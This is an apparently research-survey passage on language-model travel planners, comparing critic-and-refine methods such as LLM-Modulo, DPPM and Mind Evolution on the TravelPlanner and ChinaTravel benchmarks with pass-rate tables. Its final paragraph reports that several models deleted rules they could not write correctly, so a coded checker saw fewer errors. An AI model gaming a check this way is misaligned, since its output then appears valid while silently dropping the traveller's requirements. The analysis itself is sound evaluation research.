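The tendency to learn about cost goes back at least to *RePrompt* in 2024. Its summariser reads a batch of past attempts and identifies the main recurring problem. Another model proposes several remedies, chooses one and adds it to the agent's step-by-step instructions, and the cycle repeats until the instructions stop changing. The paper's example of a recurring problem is balancing the budget. Overspending comes up in many attempts and is easy to describe, so a method that looks for the main problem will tend to find it. A missing car might appear in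 only a few attempts and be left out of the summary, especially when the feedback rarely mentions such errors.

In *SAMULE*, Ge, Romeo and colleagues (2025) tried to get better lessons during training by having a model compare each failed plan with a reference plan that passes, sort the errors into types, and look for the same type across different requests. They used these lessons to train a smaller model that comments on new failed attempts without seeing a reference plan. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the planner, SAMULE solved 20.0% of the validation requests, compared with 5.6% for Reflexion. The agent reflects only after an attempt has failed, so it doesn't needlessly revise good plans, as an ordinary advisor can.

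Using the reference plans only to diagnose single attempts gave the 20.0%, compared with 18.3% without them. Using them again to sort the errors lowered the result to 15.6%. These are differences of a few plans, but the explanation Ge and colleagues offer is plausible. Many different plans can satisfy a request, and a model that studies one of them too closely may treat every departure from it as a mistake while missing real faults. They also describe a competing method that wrongly attributed a failed plan's problems to geography and meal times, which shows that lessons can target the wrong error even when they don't concern money.

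*AutoRefine* also reuses lessons from an agent's past attempts. If a benchmark scored those attempts, the agent may learn the benchmark's conventions along with common sense. For example, it might not plan a second visit to the same café unless the traveller asks for one.

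## Critics written as program code

An agent that writes its own list of rules can leave out important ones. Programmers can avoid this by writing the rules into a coded critic, a program that tests each draft and reports every violation. The reliable puzzle checkers were coded critics, and so was the source of coded rules in the 2024 experiment with four kinds of feedback.

If the code matches the scoring rules, the critic detects every faulty plan and never raises a false alarm, so *d* = 1 and *f* = 0. The share of valid plans after one round is then

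p + (1 − p)r

This can't be lower than *p*, so a round of revision never hurts, and the size of the gain depends entirely on the refiner.

### One critic for each rule

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) describes the best-known design, LLM-Modulo, in which a language model proposes plans and outside critics test them. Gundawar, Verma and colleagues built a version for TravelPlanner in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (May 2024).

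1. The model receives the request and the listings and writes a plan, which it then converts into a structured table.
2. A format critic checks that the table is readable and complete. The other critics can't run until it is.
3. Each remaining critic tests one rule and answers yes or no. A "no" comes with a message about the problem.
4. A controller joins the messages together, adds them to the original prompt and asks for a new plan.
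5. The loop ends when every critic approves or after ten rounds.

The critics' messages are brief. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study, gives an example in which the critics report that a room in Myrtle Beach breaks the minimum-nights rule and that the breakfast on day 3 is invalid or not in the data. As with the coded feedback in the earlier experiment, the model still has to search the listings for a replacement.

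With LLM-Modulo's critics, GPT-4-Turbo solved 37 of the 180 validation requests, up from eight, raising the final pass rate from 4.4% to 20.6%. GPT-3.5-Turbo went from none to nine. The coded rules in the experiment with four kinds of feedback led to only 25 solved requests, probably in part because they didn't cover the traveller's own requirements. LLM-Modulo's critics covered those requirements, and the share of plans that met every hard constraint rose from 24.4% to 39.4%.

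Gundawar and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-Turbo with only some of the critics switched on.

| Critics in use | All commonsense constraints met (%) | All hard constraints met (%) | Final pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Format | 4.4 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| Hard constraints | 4.4 | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| Commonsense constraints | 16.7 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| All | 13.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 |

The final pass rates differ by only a few plans. However, critics for the commonsense constraints raised the number of plans that met all of those constraints from 7 to 30, while critics for the hard constraints barely changed it. The model evidently didn't improve much on rules that nobody mentioned to it.

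Most requests still ended without a valid plan. But the critics identify which plans failed, so a travel service could withhold those and give customers only the approved ones. It could not rely on a language model's approval in this way, because the model might approve invalid plans.

### The same critics with later models

The follow-up study ran LLM-Modulo with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In June 2025, Lu, Lu and colleagues reran it with openly available models in *Decompose, Plan in Parallel, and Merge*, and compared it with their own method, DPPM, which uses the same checks. The table gives final pass rates on the validation requests.

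| Model | Single draft (%) | LLM-Modulo (%) | DPPM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.4 | 20.6 | – |
| GPT-4o | 8.3 | 23.9 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4 | 25.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.8 | 36.7 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.6 | 39.4 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.7 | 57.8 | 76.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.8 | – | 87.2 |

Apart from DeepSeek-R1, the models wrote about equally bad first drafts, but their success rates after accurate feedback ranged from 20.6% to 57.8%. Of the requests that a single draft failed, LLM-Modulo solved roughly 17% with GPT-4-Turbo, 35% with Qwen2.5-32B and 55% with DeepSeek-V3. A model's skill at writing plans is therefore a poor predictor of its skill at repairing them. Lu and colleagues removed phone numbers, web links and coordinates from the listings, which may explain some of the difference between the studies but can't explain the gap between the two models they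 tested.

DPPM makes each repair smaller by checking the plan in parts. Four agents separately plan the transport, rooms, attractions and meals, and each offers at least two options. The coded checks examine every option before another agent combines them, starting with transport and attractions, then adding rooms and finally meals. The checks run again after each step. If a room's minimum stay is too long, the agent that chose it can replace it before meals are added to the plan.

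With Qwen2.5-32B, removing the checks and revisions lowered DPPM's final pass rate from 58.9% to 20.0%, and the share of plans that met every commonsense constraint fell from 70.0% to 25.0%. Splitting up the task helped on its own, raising the final pass rate from 2.8% for a single draft to 20.0%, but the checks and revisions contributed more. Part of DPPM's lead over LLM-Modulo comes from having more attempts. When the researchers combined only the first option from each agent, the final pass rate dropped to 46.1%.

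In the follow-up study, Gundawar and colleagues also made repair easier by deleting a room from the listings whenever a critic rejected it, so the model couldn't choose it again. This raised GPT-4o's final pass rate from 21.1% to 36.1% but had almost no effect on the smaller GPT-4o mini. Their example is a studio in Los Angeles with a seven-night minimum, which can never suit a five-night stay. Deleting a room is riskier when the plan could be changed to fit it.

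### A critic and an author with a program behind them

*Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, January 2025) combined coded feedback with a much larger search. Its method, Mind Evolution, keeps a population of plans for each request and improves it over as many as ten generations. An evaluator adapted from TravelPlanner's own code scores every plan and describes its faults in words. Higher-scoring plans are more likely to become parents of new ones.

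One language model plays two characters to produce a new plan. Jane, the critic, reads the parent plans and the evaluator's reports and suggests repairs. John, the author, writes the new plan. Jane is an advisor who doesn't have to find the faults, because the evaluator reports them. The search stops at the first valid plan or after 800 attempts.

The evaluator's messages are more helpful than those in LLM-Modulo. In one published example, two people travel from South Bend to Atlanta for three days, and the draft plan has a room for the first night but not the second. The evaluator reports the missing night and the room's two-night minimum. It then suggests spending more days in Atlanta, changing the order of the cities or choosing another room. The revised plan fixes both problems by keeping the same room for both nights, which would have been impossible if the system had deleted rejected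 rooms. Jane's stated reason for reconsidering the room was its price, not the minimum stay, so the fix may have been partly luck.

Lee and colleagues compared Mind Evolution with two simpler uses of the same evaluator. With *independent attempts*, the model writes separate plans until the evaluator accepts one, up to a limit of 800. With *repeated revision*, it starts from ten drafts and revises each for up to 80 turns, with Jane and John reading the reports. The model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was small even for its time. The table gives the percentage of validation problems solved for each task, including two scheduling tasks whose rules are all stated.

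| Task | Single draft | Independent attempts | Repeated revision | Mind Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 5.6 | 55.6 | 82.8 | 95.6 |
| Trip Planning | 20.6 | 77.2 | 74.4 | 96.2 |
| Meeting Planning | 20.8 | 69.4 | 62.0 | 85.0 |

The larger Gemini 1.5 Pro solved the eight TravelPlanner requests that Flash hadn't, bringing the success rate to 100%. Together, the two models solved 999 of the 1,000 test requests.

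These results bear on whether the content of feedback matters or only the verdict, which the earlier TravelPlanner experiment left open. Independent attempts, which use only the verdict, did slightly better than repeated revision on the two tasks with stated rules, much as Stechly and colleagues found on most of their puzzles. On TravelPlanner, independent attempts did far worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because TravelPlanner has unstated rules, which a model can learn from the reports but not from a series of fresh starts. This seems plausible, since a model that sees nothing wrong with returning to a restaurant will keep doing so until it is told not to. But the tasks also differ in other ways, including the length of the listings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

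They also added Mind Evolution's components one at a time on TravelPlanner.

| Components | Requests solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Evolution without Jane or written reports | 46.1 |
| Jane added | 71.1 |
| Hints about travel planning added | 76.1 |
| The evaluator's written reports added | 91.1 |
| A language model helps choose which plans survive | 95.6 |

The reports removed 63% of the failures that remained when they were added, compared with 46% for Jane. Jane still contributed more points, 25 against 15, because Jane came first, when there were more failures left to fix. A different order would probably have changed the points each one contributed.

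It is surprising that Jane helped so much before there were any reports to read, since language models without outside feedback have mostly been poor advisors on travel plans. But the evaluator still gave better plans more chances to become parents and ended the search as soon as a plan was valid. A false alarm from Jane could therefore waste an attempt but couldn't spoil a finished plan. Bad advice does much less harm in a search like this than in a loop that passes on whatever the last round produced.

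The hints also contain some of the rules. One is a question about whether the plan meets the minimum number of nights, and the general instructions require three meals on days spent in one city. Lee and colleagues based the hints on what they found in the validation set. The published prompts don't seem to mention repeated restaurants, so the model probably had to get that rule from the reports.

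### A program that checked only the budget

A coded critic is reliable only about the rules in its code. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (Nimasha, Wijerathne and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that uses GPT-4o with a rule-based evaluator, which scores a plan on cost, use of time, route, variety and the traveller's constraints. A refiner works on the weak areas for up to five rounds, for example by replacing an expensive hotel with a cheaper one.

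On TravelPlanner, they ran the refiner once with only the budget to correct and once with all the constraints.

| | Before revision (%) | Budget only (%) | All constraints (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense checks passed | 88.9 | 81.1 | 91.9 |
| Plans that met every commonsense constraint | 35 | 35 | 55 |
| Plans that met every hard constraint | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Final pass rate | 20 or 25 | 35 | 45 |

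Correcting only the budget lowered the share of passed commonsense checks by almost eight points. The paper doesn't report which rules the revised plans broke. They may have included cheaper rooms with longer minimum stays, or repeated visits to a cheap restaurant. LRPlan's refiner similarly brought plans closer to the budget but made them less consistent with common sense.

The final pass rate still rose, so it didn't show the damage. Only 35% of the revised plans met all the commonsense constraints, and all of those plans also met the hard constraints. Even a perfect budget critic therefore couldn't have raised the final pass rate further unless more plans met the commonsense constraints.

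Nimasha and colleagues don't state how many requests these results cover. The rates for complete plans are all multiples of 5%, which would fit a sample of only 20, while the unrounded rates for single checks give whole-number counts if there were 100 plans. The unrevised planner's final pass rate is also 25% in one of their tables and 20% in the other, although its other scores are identical. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but its direction makes sense, because a refiner that gets feedback only about money isn't prompted to preserve anything else in the plan.

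### Whether the critics contain the answer

The main objection to these critics is that whoever wrote them already knew the rules. LLM-Modulo, DPPM and Mind Evolution each took their checks from TravelPlanner's evaluation code, so the program that gave the model feedback was essentially the one that scored it. The model could keep revising its plan until that program found no more errors. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can repair a plan when it knows what is wrong, but not that any agent would have noticed the fault.

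Gundawar and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write code for most of the critics, including commonsense ones, and the code worked as well as the original after small corrections. But the prompt told the model what each critic was for. This saves a programmer some work, but a person still has to think of the rule, which is the harder step. Asking the model which checks a travel plan needs and comparing its list with the benchmark's would have been more informative.

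When all the rules are in code, the advisor-refiner loop may be unnecessary. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier system in which GPT-4 translated each request into formal constraints and a conventional solver then found the plan. It solved 98.9% of the validation requests and 97.0% of the test requests without an advisor reading drafts.

A travel company can also know its rules. It has minimum stays and opening hours in its database, and if a customer complains that her plan had her driving a car she had left at home, a programmer can add a check for that. Once somebody has noticed the problem and the check is in place, the program will catch it in every plan. It doesn't matter to the traveller whether a person or a language model thought of the rule.

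This reply is convincing for rules that hold on every trip, although the code still has to express the right rule. TravelPlanner's ban on combining flights with driving catches the Nashville error, but it also rejects ordinary trips with a hire car, like the one from Kona. A better check would record where each car is on each day. The reply is weaker when the rule depends on who is travelling, because the company can't write that rule before reading the request.

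### Open-ended requests in ChinaTravel

The *ChinaTravel* benchmark (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which covers ten cities, can be used to test this reply. It separates the two kinds of rule. Twenty-five feasibility rules apply to every plan; for instance, each place must exist in the right city and the times must be accurate. The other rules come from requests that travellers wrote in their own words. The benchmark includes 154 of these requests for validation and 1,000 for testing.

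Some of the travellers' needs are only implied. In one example, children can't eat spicy food. The restaurant database has no entry for "not spicy", so a planner has to infer that it should exclude Sichuan and Chongqing cooking. A request for local food means a different cuisine in Shanghai than in Beijing.

Shao and colleagues created a small programming language for travel rules to make such requests checkable. A limit of 1,000 yuan on meals becomes a few lines of code that add up the cost of every breakfast, lunch and dinner. GPT-4o drafted the rules for each human request, and people corrected them.

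LLM-Modulo first ran with a perfect critic, which had both the feasibility rules and the corrected rules for each request. Even so, DeepSeek-V3 solved only four of the 154 trip requests (2.6%) and GPT-4o only five (3.2%). After three to five rounds, the models were correcting at most one error per round.

GPT-4o's plans met all of the travellers' own rules for 66% of the requests but met every feasibility rule for only 3%. The plans passed 87% of the individual feasibility checks, and if the 25 checks were independent, a plan with those odds would pass them all about 3% of the time. So the refiner failed most often on the rules that a company could most easily write down in advance. The researchers also had to shorten the listings to fit the models' limits, which may have removed some of the options needed to repair a plan.

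Lu and colleagues got much better results on a simplified version of the same benchmark. They changed the plan format and the scoring to match TravelPlanner, which doesn't ask for the times of meals and visits, so many of the timing checks presumably disappeared. With Qwen2.5-32B, LLM-Modulo solved 39.7% of the human requests and DPPM solved 52.5%. Every commonsense constraint was met in 72.3% of LLM-Modulo's plans. Accurate criticism can apparently work well on these trips when the plans are simpler, though both systems still had the correct rules.

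Shao and colleagues also built a system that works out the travellers' rules itself. A language model translates the request into the rule language. A search program then builds the trip one activity at a time and backs up whenever a choice breaks a rule, while the language model suggests which places to try first. The table shows the share of human requests solved with DeepSeek-V3.

| Requests | Rules translated by the model (%) | Correct rules supplied (%) |
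|---|---|---|
| Validation (154) | 37.0 | 45.4 |
| Test (1,000) | 23.3 | 31.6 |

Supplying the correct rules raised the score by about eight points on both sets, or 83 trips on the larger one, which is a fair estimate of how much misread requests lowered the score. The search caused a larger share of the failures. It had five minutes per request and, even with the correct rules, produced a plan for only 58% of the validation requests.

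The translation problem could become more prominent as planning improves, because a better planner would still follow the wrong rules. The models reproduced a rule's structure 93% of the time when it had appeared in the benchmark's artificial requests, but only 12% of the time when it was new, as it was in 84% of cases. The 12% figure may understate their ability, because the comparison looked at how the rule was written and could count an equivalent rule in another form as a miss. In a separate test, the models had to fill in names that the traveller had only implied, such as the right cuisine for a city. DeepSeek-V3 got 76% right and GPT-4o got 53%. Both models are old, and current ones may well do better.

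The translation step also had a coded critic, a program that checked whether each rule was correctly written in the rule language. It sent errors back to the model for up to five rounds. Errors fell, but partly because several models deleted the rules they couldn't write correctly. The program couldn't detect these deletions because it checked only the rules that remained. If a model deletes the rule about spicy food, the search can return a plan full of Sichuan restaurants that passes every check.
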